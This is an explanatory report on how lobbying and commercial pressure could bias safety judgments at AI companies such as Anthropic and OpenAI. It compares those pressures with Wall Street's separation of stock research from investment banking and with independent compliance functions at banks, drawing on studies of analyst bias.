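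Two of the channels the experts described depend on what safety staff know or write. In 15 of the 17 interviews, experts cited agenda-setting, which means steering what lawmakers think about. One expert thought that voluntary policies, such as the first version of Anthropic's safety framework, were in effect setting the agenda for regulation. In nine interviews, experts cited "information management", which usually meant that companies withheld important facts about their models or how they developed them. Companies can also publicize flattering examples of responsible conduct to suggest that regulators needn't step in.

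A former congressional staffer said that large companies may want to turn their existing practices into law so that they avoid new spending while their competitors have to catch up.

This is good evidence that people close to the process consider these distortions plausible, but it doesn't show that any company changed a test result. Outsiders would rarely be able to tell if one had. Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed didn't think that companies had captured US AI policy. Capture also requires harm to the public, which is hard to establish because the experts named 14 different goals for AI regulation.

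### OpenAI's economists

The closest thing to evidence of actual bias comes from research on jobs and the economy. Tom Cunningham, an economics researcher, left OpenAI in September 2025. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*, he wrote in a farewell message that his team was torn between doing serious research and serving as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm".

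Four people told *Wired* anonymously that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on AI's economic harms. They said this contributed to the departure of at least two employees, according to beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*, which summarizes the *Wired* article. One of them, Cunningham, went to METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI in a Bad Light*.

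OpenAI replied that it had only expanded the team's scope. It called the team's analysis rigorous and said it covered disruption as well as benefits. In an internal memo quoted by Briefly, the writer denied wanting to avoid hard subjects and argued that OpenAI is more than a research institution. The writer said that because OpenAI puts AI into the world, "we are expected to take agency for the outcomes", so the company should also "build the solutions".

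The point about responsibility is fair, since a company that predicts mass layoffs and offers no help would look callous. But the same principle could justify withholding a finding until the company has a solution to announce with it, and some kinds of job loss may never have one.

The economists once worked closer to the safety staff. According to Fortune (2024), they were a sub-team of AGI Readiness, which advised on preparing for very capable AI, until OpenAI closed that group and moved their work elsewhere.

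This allegation of actual bias in what OpenAI chose to publish is credible but disputed. Cunningham is a named insider with direct knowledge, and *Wired*'s other sources supported his account. But the articles above all retell *Wired*'s report, so they don't corroborate each other, and nobody appears to have produced a study that OpenAI suppressed. OpenAI could also have widened the team's scope while becoming more cautious about bad news, in which case both sides are partly right. Nobody seems to have accused the company of falsifying results.

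The economists weren't safety enforcers either, because they couldn't stop a release. But their case shows that one company's bias can differ by subject. OpenAI allegedly favored reassuring findings about jobs. A year later, its leaders were publicly warning that AI "vastly beyond our understanding" might be impossible to control, which would give the company a reason to favor alarming findings on that subject.

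### Anthropic turns promises into recommendations

In its February 2026 safety framework, Anthropic reduced what it required of itself and planned to lobby for some of what it dropped. Earlier versions committed Anthropic to reducing its own models' risks to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. The new version separates a company plan, which Anthropic expects to carry out regardless, from recommendations for the whole industry, which it doesn't promise to follow alone. Anthropic hopes to advance the recommendations by setting an example, solving technical problems, working through industry groups and lobbying.

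The gap between the company's plan and the recommendations can be large. For a model that could greatly speed up AI research, the recommendations call for a strong argument that even a team backed by a leading government couldn't use or steal the model to help cause a catastrophe. For the same model, the plan includes security projects, detailed internal records and alignment tests, but no guarantee that these will be enough.

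Anthropic said it made the change because of a collective action problem. If one careful developer pauses while the others continue, the least careful developers set the pace. The careful developer also can no longer do useful safety research, so the world may end up less safe. Anthropic said that this situation hadn't arisen yet but was likely enough to prepare for.

The argument is reasonable, since the total risk does depend on every developer. But Anthropic's executives decide when it applies. They judge whether rivals are careless enough to justify going ahead, and their company profits if they say yes. Lobbying also makes saying yes more comfortable, because executives who ask for a law against some danger can feel they have done something about it.

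The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued more harshly in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the framework contains almost no meaningful commitments about releasing models, since Anthropic can change it at any time and judges for itself whether its safety arguments are strong. Anthropic promises to make a strong case for safety if it has a significant lead, and to at least match competitors that have strong protections. Mowshowitz noted that these promises don't cover the situation he considers most likely, in which Anthropic has no significant lead and a strong competitor has weaker protections.

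Mowshowitz also wondered whether Anthropic had called its roadmap items "goals" to avoid violating California's SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act. If a law penalizes a company for breaking its own safety promises, the company has an incentive to promise less. The lobbyists who helped shape the law would understand this especially well. But Mowshowitz offered no evidence that this was the reason.

One part of the change could reduce bias. No finding in Anthropic's periodic Risk Reports automatically forces the company to stop anything. Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic sees this as an advantage because it makes the reports more likely to be honest and complete, and Mowshowitz agreed. An author whose findings could block a product launch has more reason to soften them. But the pressure from lobbying remains, because lawmakers can read the public reports.

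Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap (Anthropic, 2026) lists policy goals alongside safety goals. On October 19, 2026, the company added two policy goals. By December 15 it would publish a proposal on how governments can support independent evaluators inside AI companies. By January 15 it would publish a framework for controlling the pace of AI development or explain why it had decided not to. On the same day it retired its only alignment goal while it considered a replacement. That left five goals, including two about policy and none mainly about alignment.

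This looks like what Holmström and Milgrom would predict. A company can finish a policy paper by a deadline, and the goal on pace counts as met even if Anthropic publishes only an explanation. It is much harder to tell when a model is aligned enough.

But the timing is weak evidence that policy goals crowded out the alignment goal. Anthropic gave separate reasons for retiring the goal. For example, it had checked a sample of its training data against its principles for the model's behavior and found nothing its existing reviews had missed. It also admitted that it had tested its alignment arguments less extensively than it intended. It reported progress elsewhere, including an automated system for attacking its biological weapons safeguards that matched or beat the best human attempt in all 24 comparisons. The framework and the roadmap show a motive for bias and some ways it could operate,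 but they don't show that anyone changed a safety judgment to help the lobbyists.

### The capture charge against Dario Amodei

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, does both jobs. He shares the final decision on releases and is the company's most prominent advocate for regulation. On November 30, 2026, he proposed federal legislation with mandatory risk assessments, outside audits, evaluators inside the companies, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model can help develop the next one. The legislation would also let the government block training or releases.

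David Sacks, a venture capitalist and adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture". According to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), he argued that the rules would impose fixed costs. A large company with one family of models can absorb the cost of an audit, but a business that makes many small custom models might have to pay it repeatedly.

Sacks had made the same charge in October 2025, when he was the White House "AI czar". He accused Anthropic of a regulatory capture strategy "based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Jack Clark of Anthropic called the attack "perplexing" and said that the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

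The more recent argument is about how to separate large developers from small ones. In October 2026 Sacks criticized a draft bill that he said Anthropic had written. It would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOPs (arithmetic operations). He said some of the ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). But he pointed out that the leading models now take roughly 10²⁷ FLOPs, or 100 times as much, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). As computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold would cover more and more small companies.

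Amodei had answered an earlier version of the charge in August, saying that Anthropic tries to design proposals that slow down frontier companies and help smaller competitors. As Kahn (2026) explains in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, many of the rules Anthropic has supported exempt companies with low revenue or low training costs, or apply only to the most advanced models. This is a good answer to the claim that Anthropic wants to burden startups in general, but it doesn't settle whether 10²⁵ FLOPs is the right threshold, since a startup with little revenue could still train a model above it. Safety can also be a reason to cover some smaller models, because users can download them and remove their safeguards.

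The proposed waiting period would probably set Anthropic back more than a startup, because frontier companies rely on each new model to build the next. The proposal is therefore less likely to be simply a plot against startups. But a general slowdown can still benefit whichever company is ahead. Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was in the lead and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei first called for a slower pace.

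The proposals also fit the pattern of promoting rules that a company already meets. Terry (2026) noted in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei touted Anthropic's voluntary adoption of some of them. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called these steps "a demonstration of our belief in these principles". So some of Anthropic's safety decisions are now also part of its case to Congress. Because this lobbying favors caution, an enforcer would probably find it easier to delay a model, but might find it harder to report that a precaution was useless.

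Even Sacks has conceded that Anthropic may have acted for ideological rather than commercial reasons, according to MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative group. A sincere motive weakens the charge of self-dealing but doesn't remove the risk of bias. Someone convinced that AI is dangerous may read an ambiguous test result as alarming without any thought of profit. Sacks, a venture capitalist, has his own interests, since new rules might burden the startups that venture capitalists invest in.

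Congress hasn't passed the proposals, so no regulatory capture has happened yet. The charge of fear-mongering is more relevant to safety enforcement, because it implies that Anthropic exaggerates its findings. To support that charge, critics would need to show that Anthropic overstated particular results.

On the Monday that Amodei published his proposals, Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards. The timing helped his argument. Experts noted that the attack would take an impractical amount of computing power, but cryptographers were alarmed enough to form an emergency review group. Their reaction suggests that the finding was important, whatever the reason for its timing.

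## What happened when Wall Street separated research from investment banking?

Economists have measured how much conflicts of interest bias people's work at banks, but not at AI companies. The Global Settlement made twelve banks separate their stock analysts, who advised the public on which shares to buy, from their investment bankers, who collected fees from the companies that issued the shares. Analysts at many firms rate the same companies, so researchers can compare analysts who have a conflict of interest with those who don't. Bias toward the banks' own clients fell sharply at the twelve banks, although separation may not be the only cause.

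### How banking fees reached the analysts

A stock analyst studies the companies in one industry, forecasts their earnings, and publishes reports that usually give each stock a rating such as buy, hold or sell. An investment banker helps companies raise money by selling shares or bonds, and advises them on mergers. A company is unlikely to hire a bank whose analyst tells investors to sell its shares, so a bank that does both has a reason to want favorable ratings.

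By 2000, bankers also had ways to get favorable research from analysts. According to GAO's *Securities Research* (2012), a review by the US Congress's audit office, regulators alleged that bankers graded the analysts, influenced their pay, helped choose which companies they covered, and implicitly promised potential clients favorable reports. At one point, analysts had 35 buy recommendations outstanding for every sell recommendation.

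The best-known case is that of Jack Grubman, who covered telecommunications companies at Salomon Smith Barney, part of Citigroup. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, described his work in its *Complaint* against him. From 1999 to 2001, the bank earned more than $790 million in banking fees from companies Grubman covered, and he earned more than $48 million. In 2000, the investment bankers ranked him first among the bank's analysts, while the brokers who dealt with ordinary customers ranked him last. One of those brokers wrote, "Let him be a banker, not a research analyst".

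In April 2001, after the telecom company Winstar went bankrupt, Grubman told colleagues that six similar companies "must not remain buys". The head of investment banking phoned him and said that downgrades would anger the companies and the bank would lose business. Grubman kept the buy ratings for two to six and a half months. In June he reminded the head of US stock research that he had wanted to downgrade the banking clients months earlier "but got huge pushback from banking".

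Grubman settled with NASD, then a self-regulatory body for the securities industry, without admitting or denying its findings. Regulators permanently barred him from the industry, and he agreed to pay $15 million, according to the SEC. No court ruled on the allegations, but the e-mails show fairly clearly what he thought and why he didn't publish it.

Grubman also reviewed the bankers' proposed deals and vetoed those he couldn't support. His veto is the closest parallel to a safety enforcer's power to stop a release. It probably kept some bad offerings off the market, which is a reason not to cut analysts off from bankers completely. But he also helped sell the deals he approved, and the bankers evaluated his work.

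Merrill Lynch already had a sort of information barrier, a rule in its manual that forbade analysts, with a few exceptions, to show unpublished ratings to bankers. According to the SEC's *Complaint* against Henry Blodget, Merrill's senior internet analyst, his team did so anyway. Before the team began covering GoTo.com, a banker told them to wait until the share price reached $10 and then publish a particular rating, which they did. Merrill also counted banking revenue when it set these analysts' pay, and a rule against sharing ratings is unlikely to hold if people's bonuses depend on breaking it.

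### What the settlement required

Ten banks agreed to the Global Settlement in April 2003, and two more settled on essentially the same terms in 2004. Together they paid more than $1.4 billion. The structural reforms are in the SEC's *Addendum A*, a set of promises attached to the court judgments.

The first requirement barred analysts from reporting to investment bankers, even indirectly. The heads of research and investment banking could share a boss only if that boss had no direct responsibility for investment banking. Under an equivalent rule at an AI company, a chief executive who lobbies in person, as Anthropic's Dario Amodei does, could not supervise the head of safety enforcement.

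Senior managers set the research budget without input from the bankers and without regard to particular banking revenues. Every year, the board's audit committee or a similar independent group reviewed the budgeting process. This prevented an easy form of retaliation, since a banker who couldn't dismiss an analyst might otherwise have cut the whole department's funding.

The rules on pay were stricter. Bankers could not evaluate analysts or influence their pay, which could not depend on investment banking revenue even indirectly. A significant part of a lead analyst's pay had to depend on measures of quality and accuracy, such as how their forecasts compared with other firms' forecasts. Research managers had to write the criteria in advance and record the reasons for each pay decision. However, pay could still depend on the whole bank's results, to which investment banking contributed a lot.

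An AI company could copy most of this but would have trouble with the accuracy measures, because a safety enforcer's judgments are much harder to check than a quarterly earnings forecast.

Bankers also lost their say in which companies the analysts covered. A bank that stopped covering a company had to publish a final report explaining why. Grubman's team had almost never rated a stock below neutral and had instead dropped coverage, which let the bank avoid criticizing a client.

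Analysts could not help solicit banking business. They could no longer attend "pitches", the meetings where a bank tries to win a client, or join the "road shows" where a company and its bankers promote a share offering to investors.

Bankers and analysts could discuss banking or research only through research managers or with legal or compliance staff present. Under these conditions, a banker could ask for an analyst's opinion of a proposed deal, and an analyst could start a conversation about industry trends, but neither could use these talks to have the analyst identify possible deals. They could talk freely about anything else, although the two departments had to be physically separate. When a committee was deciding whether the bank should take on a deal, it could ask for the analyst's views with the bankers in the room, but it also had to give the analyst a chance to speak without them.

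That last provision seems especially useful for AI companies. It lets people with commercial or political goals hear and answer the expert's objections, while still letting the expert tell the decision-makers things that would be awkward to say in front of a colleague.

Each bank also had to create a committee without bankers to review rating changes. Staff had to report immediately any attempt to influence research for the sake of banking business, even a failed one. Anthropic's reporting channel is narrower than this requirement.

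An independent monitor then reviewed whether each bank's new procedures worked. The bank paid the monitor but could not end the appointment without the SEC staff's approval, and the monitor could not take other work from the bank for three years afterward.

Finally, each bank had to buy research from at least three outside providers for five years and offer it free to its US customers. Account statements for ordinary customers had to show an outside rating, if one existed, next to the bank's own. Merrill agreed to spend $75 million on the outside research, according to the SEC's *Merrill Lynch, Pierce, Fenner & Smith Incorporated; Henry M. Blodget* (2003). The banks also had to warn readers about their conflicts on the first page of every report, and publish their analysts' ratings and forecasts each quarter so that anyone could check them.

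Other banks had to follow industry-wide rules that NASD and the New York Stock Exchange adopted between 2002 and 2005. These had much in common with the settlement. Bankers could not supervise analysts or approve their reports, and analysts could not receive pay for specific banking deals. Later amendments banned analysts from pitches and road shows. The rules were weaker than the settlement in some respects and stricter in others, such as their ban on retaliation against analysts who published unfavorable research on a client.

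### Did the bias go away?

Affiliation bias, analysts' extra optimism about their own bank's clients, mostly disappeared from buy recommendations after the reforms, according to Kadan, Madureira and colleagues (2009) in *Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations*. They compared recommendations from November 2000 to August 2002 with those from September 2002 to December 2004. In the earlier period, analysts whose firms had recently underwritten a company's shares (arranged their sale) were more likely than others to rate the stock a buy. In the later period they were no more likely to do so, but they were still reluctant to issue negative ratings.

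Analysts' ratings became less biased but also less informative overall. Kadan and colleagues found that buy recommendations became rarer and more informative, while neutral and negative ones became more common and less informative. Many firms had also replaced their five rating categories with three, so analysts could no longer use the rating alone to distinguish an excellent stock from a good one.

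This study covers the settlement and the industry-wide rules together, and its later period begins before the settlement. A lot else was also changing at the time, as Dambra, Field and colleagues point out in *The Consequences to Analyst Involvement in the IPO Process* (2018). For example, a rule from 2000 had stopped companies from giving analysts important news before telling the public, and the stock market had crashed. Buy recommendations had been declining since the middle of 2000, and by June 2003 there were only three for every sell. The first court judgments under the settlement came that October, so the new departments and chaperones can't have caused most of this decline.

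A later study by Larocque, Shane Corwin and Michael Stegemoller separates the twelve banks from the rest. Larocque summarizes it in *Investment Banking Relationships and Analyst Affiliation Bias*. The researchers compared recommendations from 1998 to 2009 with the median recommendation for the same stock. If most analysts rated a company a hold and the analyst at its own bank rated it a buy, the difference counted as optimism. They treated a company as a client if the bank had underwritten its shares or bonds or advised it on a merger.

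Before the settlement, analysts at both the twelve sanctioned banks and the other banks were biased toward their banks' clients. Afterward, the bias fell by as much as 81% at the sanctioned banks and had vanished by the end of the study. It remained strong at the other banks, where analysts still gave clients more positive ratings and fewer negative ones than other analysts did, even though the industry-wide rules applied to them.

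This comparison is the best evidence that something about the settlement worked, because a crash or a change in public mood should have affected analysts at both groups of banks. It is imperfect because regulators didn't choose the twelve banks at random, but it is much better evidence than a count of analysts' buy ratings.

GAO reached a similar but more cautious conclusion when it reviewed ten studies in 2012. Six of them had examined whether analysts became less optimistic, and five found that they did. The exception didn't account for differences between analysts. On other questions the results were mixed:

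- Only one of three studies found that following analysts' recommendations became more profitable.
- Of four studies on how informative recommendations were, three found no improvement or a decline.
- Of two studies on earnings forecasts, one found that investment bank analysts became less accurate compared with other analysts. The other found that forecasts had been too high before the settlement and that this bias declined.

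Officials at one money management firm told GAO that research had become more independent but not necessarily better.

The evidence on merger advice is also mixed. *Was the Global Settlement Effective in Mitigating Systematic Bias in Affiliated Analyst Recommendations?* (Wu, Wilson and Wu, 2017) studied analysts whose banks were advising a company on a merger. It compared the United States with countries where the settlement had no direct effect, which helps to rule out worldwide changes in optimism as the explanation. Over the 180 days around a merger announcement, these analysts' bias fell significantly more in the United States than elsewhere. The results for the 90 days before an announcement were inconsistent.

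### Separation or punishment?

The twelve banks got stricter rules than their competitors, but also fines, bad publicity and close attention from regulators. Any of these could explain why their analysts changed. Larocque and her coauthors think the analysts changed mainly because biased research had become more costly for the sanctioned banks. They also conclude that the industry-wide rules were largely ineffective at the other large banks.

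The behavior of individual analysts gives some support to this view. At the sanctioned banks, the bias that lingered after the settlement came from analysts who had worked there before it. New analysts at those banks showed none, while new analysts at the other banks were biased. The sanctioned banks applied the same reporting lines and contact rules to old and new analysts, so if those rules were all that mattered, the two groups should have behaved alike. Larocque suggests that a shift in culture, hiring or training explains the difference.

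Separation could still have contributed to that shift. If bankers can't influence an analyst's evaluation or pay, research managers have less reason to hire people the bankers will like. It might take years for this to affect a whole department. And because the settlement was stricter than the industry-wide rules in some respects, such as requiring chaperones, we can't tell from the study how the twelve banks would have behaved if regulators had only fined them.

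Regulators viewed the industry-wide rules more favorably. Between 2005 and 2010, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which replaced NASD in 2007, and its predecessors conducted 791 routine examinations that covered the rules. They found deficiencies in 309 examinations but considered most of the deficiencies minor. FINRA took only ten enforcement actions over conflicts between research and banking. Officials at FINRA and the SEC told GAO that these findings suggested the rules were working.

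Larocque's results cast doubt on that, since they show strong bias at unsanctioned banks during most of the same years. An analyst can follow every rule about pay and meetings and still rate a client too favorably. Examiners can check whether a bank has a firewall much more easily than whether a particular buy rating should have been a hold. An AI company's auditors would face the same problem if they checked only who reported to whom.

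Even checking the firewall can be hard. At one of the twelve banks, the system that was supposed to block electronic messages between analysts and bankers failed for almost nine months. FINRA's examiners learned of it because the bank told them.

An AI company that separated its departments voluntarily would have less reason to fear biased findings than any of the banks did, because even the unsanctioned banks could face fines for breaking the rules. The 81% reduction is therefore probably a poor estimate of what voluntary separation would achieve, though the banking evidence doesn't show that it would fail.

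### Who was misled?

Biased ratings do less harm if investors know about the bias and discount the ratings accordingly. In *Do Analyst Conflicts Matter?*, Agrawal and Chen (2008) tested whether investors did this. They matched 110,493 recommendations from 1994 to 2003 with financial data on the 232 firms that issued them. They measured each firm's conflict by the share of its revenue that came from investment banking and from brokerage, the business of trading shares for customers. Brokerage also rewards optimism because most investors sell only shares they already own, so more people can act on a buy recommendation than on a sell recommendation.

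Firms with bigger conflicts issued more positive recommendations, and investment banking had an especially strong effect during the late-1990s bubble. But investors seemed to understand this. When a highly conflicted analyst upgraded a stock, its price rose less than after other upgrades. When such an analyst downgraded a stock, its price fell more, presumably because investors took bad news more seriously from someone with a reason to hide it. Over the next year, stocks did no worse after recommendations from conflicted analysts than after others. Agrawal and Chen concluded that conflicted analysts couldn't systematically mislead investors.

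Crawford and Sobel's theory of biased advice would suggest this. The theory also implies that a safety warning should be most convincing when it hurts the company that issues it. A company that lobbies for regulation can't expect lawmakers to find its warnings as convincing, because they also support its lobbying.

But stock prices reflect the views of the people who trade the most money, and those people sometimes knew more than the public. In February 2001, Grubman's team published a report that told investors to buy shares in Focal Communications and predicted that the price would roughly double. On the same day, according to the SEC, Grubman wrote that "every single smart buysider" (an analyst or manager at an investment fund) expected the shares to become worthless. Ordinary customers saw only the published report, but when an institutional investor privately asked one of Grubman's colleagues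 whether to bet against Focal, the colleague replied, "Focal definitely".

Several studies suggest that small investors are easier to mislead. According to Dambra and colleagues, Malmendier and Shanthikumar found in 2007 that small investors don't fully correct for analysts' bias. De Franco, Lu and Vasvari studied the periods when analysts at the twelve banks had allegedly issued biased recommendations. Their 2007 study found evidence that the recommendations transferred wealth from individuals to institutions, according to GAO.

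These findings partly conflict with Agrawal and Chen's. If prices already allow for the bias, a trusting investor who buys a stock still pays a fair price on average. One possible explanation is that the market corrected for the bias across thousands of ordinary recommendations but not in the worst cases, which regulators had picked out. The economist Erik Sirri argued in 2004 that the SEC's cases hadn't clearly linked the conflicts to investors' losses.

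A few customers did recover money. Debases Kanjilal, a pediatrician, claimed to have lost about half a million dollars because Blodget kept recommending InfoSpace as its shares fell. Merrill settled with him for $400,000, according to CNN Money's *Merrill settles complaint* (2001). The settlement doesn't prove that the recommendation caused his losses.

The gap between large and small investors seems to have outlasted the reforms. A more recent study examined 3,563 "top picks", the stocks in which analysts say they have the most confidence, from 1999 to 2016. Top picks were more likely than ordinary buy recommendations to be banking clients, but they were also better investments. Unlike individuals, institutions could tell the good picks from the bad ones. According to Institutional Investor's *After Regulators Cracked Down, Wall Street Banks Cleaned Up Their Research*, Sinan Gokkaya, who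 co-wrote the study, explained that institutions pay for direct access to analysts and so learn much more than the published reports contain.

Lawmakers who read an AI company's safety report may be more like individual investors than institutional ones. Some have expert staff who know what to discount, but many don't. Skepticism from a few senators also may not be enough to win a vote, even though a few skeptical traders with enough money can correct a stock price for everyone.

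### What happened when analysts rejoined the deals

In April 2012, Congress partly reversed the separation with the Jumpstart Our Business Startups (JOBS) Act. The law was meant to make it easier for companies with less than $1 billion in annual revenue to hold an initial public offering (IPO), their first sale of shares to the public. Analysts at the banks handling these IPOs could again attend pitch meetings. They could also join the sessions in which bankers examine the company's business, and talk to potential investors at the bankers' request before the shares went on sale.

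Analysts still could not join road shows or promise favorable coverage, and their pay still could not depend on investment banking revenue. The law is a useful experiment because it increased contact between analysts and bankers without changing the rules on pay.

In principle, the change could have improved the analysts' work by letting them learn more about the company from its managers and about its industry from the bankers. Before Twitter's IPO in 2013, analysts at the banks involved expected its 2015 revenue to be about 28% lower than other analysts did. The banks' analysts had better access to Twitter's executives, so their forecast may have been better informed. But they hadn't published it, and the banks' clients heard about it in private conversations.

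Dambra and colleagues tested whether the extra access made forecasts more accurate overall. They studied IPOs from January 2004 to June 2014, excluding several months in 2012 when banks were unsure what the new law allowed. Their main comparison used 506 companies, 411 of them small enough to qualify under the law. Each of the 506 had at least one "affiliated" analyst, who worked for a bank that helped sell the shares, and at least one who didn't.

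For each company, the researchers measured the gap in accuracy between affiliated analysts' earnings forecasts and other analysts' forecasts. They then compared how this gap changed at small companies after the law passed with how it changed at larger companies, which the law didn't cover. A general shift in the market would have affected both groups.

The affiliated analysts' forecast errors grew by 0.42% of the share price compared with the control groups. For a $20 share, that is about 8 cents on a quarterly earnings forecast, which is a lot for a company that earns, say, 25 cents a quarter. The analysts' optimism increased by a similar amount, so most of the added error probably came from forecasts that were too high, which pleased the bank's client.

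Investors reacted less to these analysts' reports than before, so they apparently noticed some of the bias, but they didn't notice all of it. Suppose someone bought shares in one of the small companies five trading days after the first affiliated analyst's report and held them until just after the company next announced its earnings. Before the law, the shares did about 0.3% worse than the market on average, a difference that could easily be chance. After the law, they did 3.7% worse, and the buyer lost money about 60% of the time.

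Dambra and colleagues think that the losers were mostly individuals, who tend to buy when the first reports appear, and that institutions often sold to them. They inferred this from earlier research because they didn't track who made each trade.

One possible reason analysts became more biased, even though the pay rules hadn't changed, is that optimism became more useful to the banks. After the law, it was more strongly associated with heavy trading and higher IPO prices. Trading brings in commissions, which can affect analysts' pay, and the banks usually charged 7% of the money raised, so a higher IPO price meant a higher fee. Dambra and colleagues caution that they can't show that optimism caused these effects. Analysts may also have felt pressure just from sitting in meetings with the bankers and the client.

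The main result also calls for some caution. The law also ended a 40-day waiting period before affiliated analysts could publish reports on small companies, and it attracted different kinds of companies to the market, especially in biotechnology. The results held up when the researchers compared similar companies before and after the law and when they excluded biotechnology and pharmaceutical companies. But they had data on only 37 larger IPOs after the law, and their findings may not apply to older companies.

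Larocque and her coauthors found that the industry-wide rules limiting contact had little effect, so it is a little surprising that more contact made such a difference in the study by Dambra and colleagues. But the two studies measured different things. Larocque's team looked at ratings of all kinds of companies, while Dambra's looked at earnings forecasts for companies that had just gone public. Analysts probably face the most pressure around an IPO, when the client is watching and there is little public information to contradict them.

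This result suggests that pay rules alone may not be enough to keep safety enforcers independent at AI companies. An enforcer whose bonus has nothing to do with legislation might still go easier on a model after working with lobbyists for weeks on briefings for senators. The result also weakens the argument that the better information departments get from contact with each other outweighs the harm, at least where one department has a strong interest in what the other concludes.

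### The end of the settlement

Under the settlement's terms, new rules could replace it, and after five years the banks could ask a court to change whatever remained. In 2010 they tried to end the restrictions, but the SEC agreed only in part, according to Cydney Posner of the law firm Cooley. The court removed some of the terms, mostly those that similar industry-wide rules covered.

In 2015 FINRA introduced Rule 2241, which now governs conflicts between stock research and investment banking across the industry. Under this rule, bankers can't supervise analysts, review their draft reports or influence their pay. Analysts can't solicit banking business, and their pay can't depend on what they contribute to it. Firms must have information barriers, but can decide when a conversation between analysts and bankers needs a chaperone. Firms that do very little investment banking are exempt from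 some of the requirements.

The banks asked the court in June and December 2025 to end the settlement's remaining terms. The SEC consented on December 5, citing Rule 2241 and the original plan for the terms to expire, according to its *Global Research Analyst Settlement* (2025). The court later approved the change. In *Statement On The Global Research Analyst Settlement*, SEC commissioner Uyeda (2025) called the old requirements outdated and costly and said that removing them would make more stock research available.

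Arthur Levitt, who led the SEC from 1993 to 2001, objected in a *Wall Street Journal* article titled "The SEC May Make Wall Street Analysts Corrupt Again". His main concern was the loss of the chaperones. He had earlier said in an interview for Frontline's *The Wall Street Fix* that the settlement meant little unless banks separated research and investment banking completely and admitted publicly what they had done.

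FINRA's chief executive, Robert Cook, replied to him in *Time to Move On*. Cook argued that the settlement covered only the survivors of the original twelve banks, while FINRA's rules also apply to more than 250 other firms. He added that FINRA's rules go further in some ways because they cover every important conflict that could affect research, including those unrelated to investment banking.

The two also drew opposite lessons from a 2014 case. Levitt had described an analyst at a firm outside the settlement who improperly helped the firm compete for a role in a planned IPO. Cook pointed out that the settlement hadn't stopped analysts at several banks still under it from doing the same thing for the same IPO, and that FINRA had punished all of these firms under its own rules, without needing the settlement.

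Cook is right that the case doesn't show the settlement was essential, but it doesn't show the chaperones were useless either, because nobody knows how many other analysts they deterred. The case also casts some doubt on the theory that punishment permanently changed the culture of the twelve banks. Larocque and her coauthors found no remaining bias at those banks by 2009, yet a few years later analysts at several of them were breaking one of the reform's simplest rules.

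Cook has a stake in the argument, since he runs the organization that wrote and enforces Rule 2241. The rule may well be good enough, but the main studies of analysts' bias can't show whether it is, because their data end before the rule existed. Larocque's end in 2009 and Dambra's in 2014.

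## Does an independent compliance or risk function make a bank safer?

Banks employ risk managers, who limit how much the bank could lose, and compliance officers, who check that it obeys laws and its own rules. Part of their job is to stop transactions, which makes their work closer to that of an AI company's safety enforcers than the work of stock analysts, who mostly publish opinions. US banks that gave their risk managers more power took fewer of the risks that led to the 2008 financial crisis, though other differences between the banks may explain this. Independent risk staff have also failed badly at some large institutions. Banks designed these arrangements to resist pressure from staff who bring in revenue, so the evidence is less relevant to pressure from lobbyists.

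### Three lines of defense

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and bank regulators, writes international guidance that each country applies in its own way. Its chapter on how banks should govern themselves, the Basel Committee's *Corporate governance* (2026), divides responsibility for risk among three "lines of defense":

1. The business units make the loans and trades, and are responsible for the risks they take.
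2. Risk management and compliance oversee those risks, independently of the business units.
3. Internal audit checks the work of the other two lines and reports to the board.

Suppose a loan officer wants to lend $50 million to a property developer. She has to judge whether the developer can repay it. A risk manager checks whether the bank already has too much money in property, and a compliance officer checks whether the developer is laundering money. Later, an auditor checks whether all three did their jobs.

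The arrangement has drawbacks. In its *3 Lines Model and Risk Register* (2023), FMSB called the arrangement a force for good but linked it to siloed knowledge and disputes over accountability. FMSB is an industry standards body, so its members face these problems themselves. When several people review the same loan, each can also assume that someone else has caught any mistakes.

Some banks reduce the isolation by rotating staff between business units and risk management. The Basel Committee sees advantages in this because risk managers learn how the business works and gain standing with the people they oversee. But it advises against letting risk managers oversee activities they used to run. By the same logic, a former lobbyist shouldn't judge a model that she promoted to lawmakers.

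### What the Basel Committee means by independence

The Basel Committee's *Compliance and the compliance function in banks* (2005) sets out four elements of independence: compliance should have a formal status within the bank, a head with overall responsibility, staff with no conflicting duties, and staff access to the information and people they need. In 2026 the committee condensed its guidance without adding new expectations, according to A&O Shearman's *BCBS consults on consolidated guidelines and sound practices for banks and supervisors* (2026).

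Formal status means that a written policy gives compliance staff certain rights and everyone at the bank knows about them. The condensed version, the Basel Committee's *Compliance functions* (2026), includes the rights to investigate possible breaches and to bring in outside experts. Compliance staff normally report to senior management, but they should also be able to go directly to the board. The committee suggests that directors meet the head of compliance at least once a year.

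Ideally, compliance officers work only on compliance. Small banks can't always afford this, so the committee lets their compliance staff do other work if it doesn't create a conflict of interest. Compliance officers' pay shouldn't depend on the profits of the business unit they oversee, though it can depend on the profits of the whole bank. The Global Settlement made the same compromise for stock analysts.

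When the head of compliance leaves, the bank should tell its board and the government agency that supervises it, and give the reasons. This makes it harder to quietly get rid of someone for asking too many questions.

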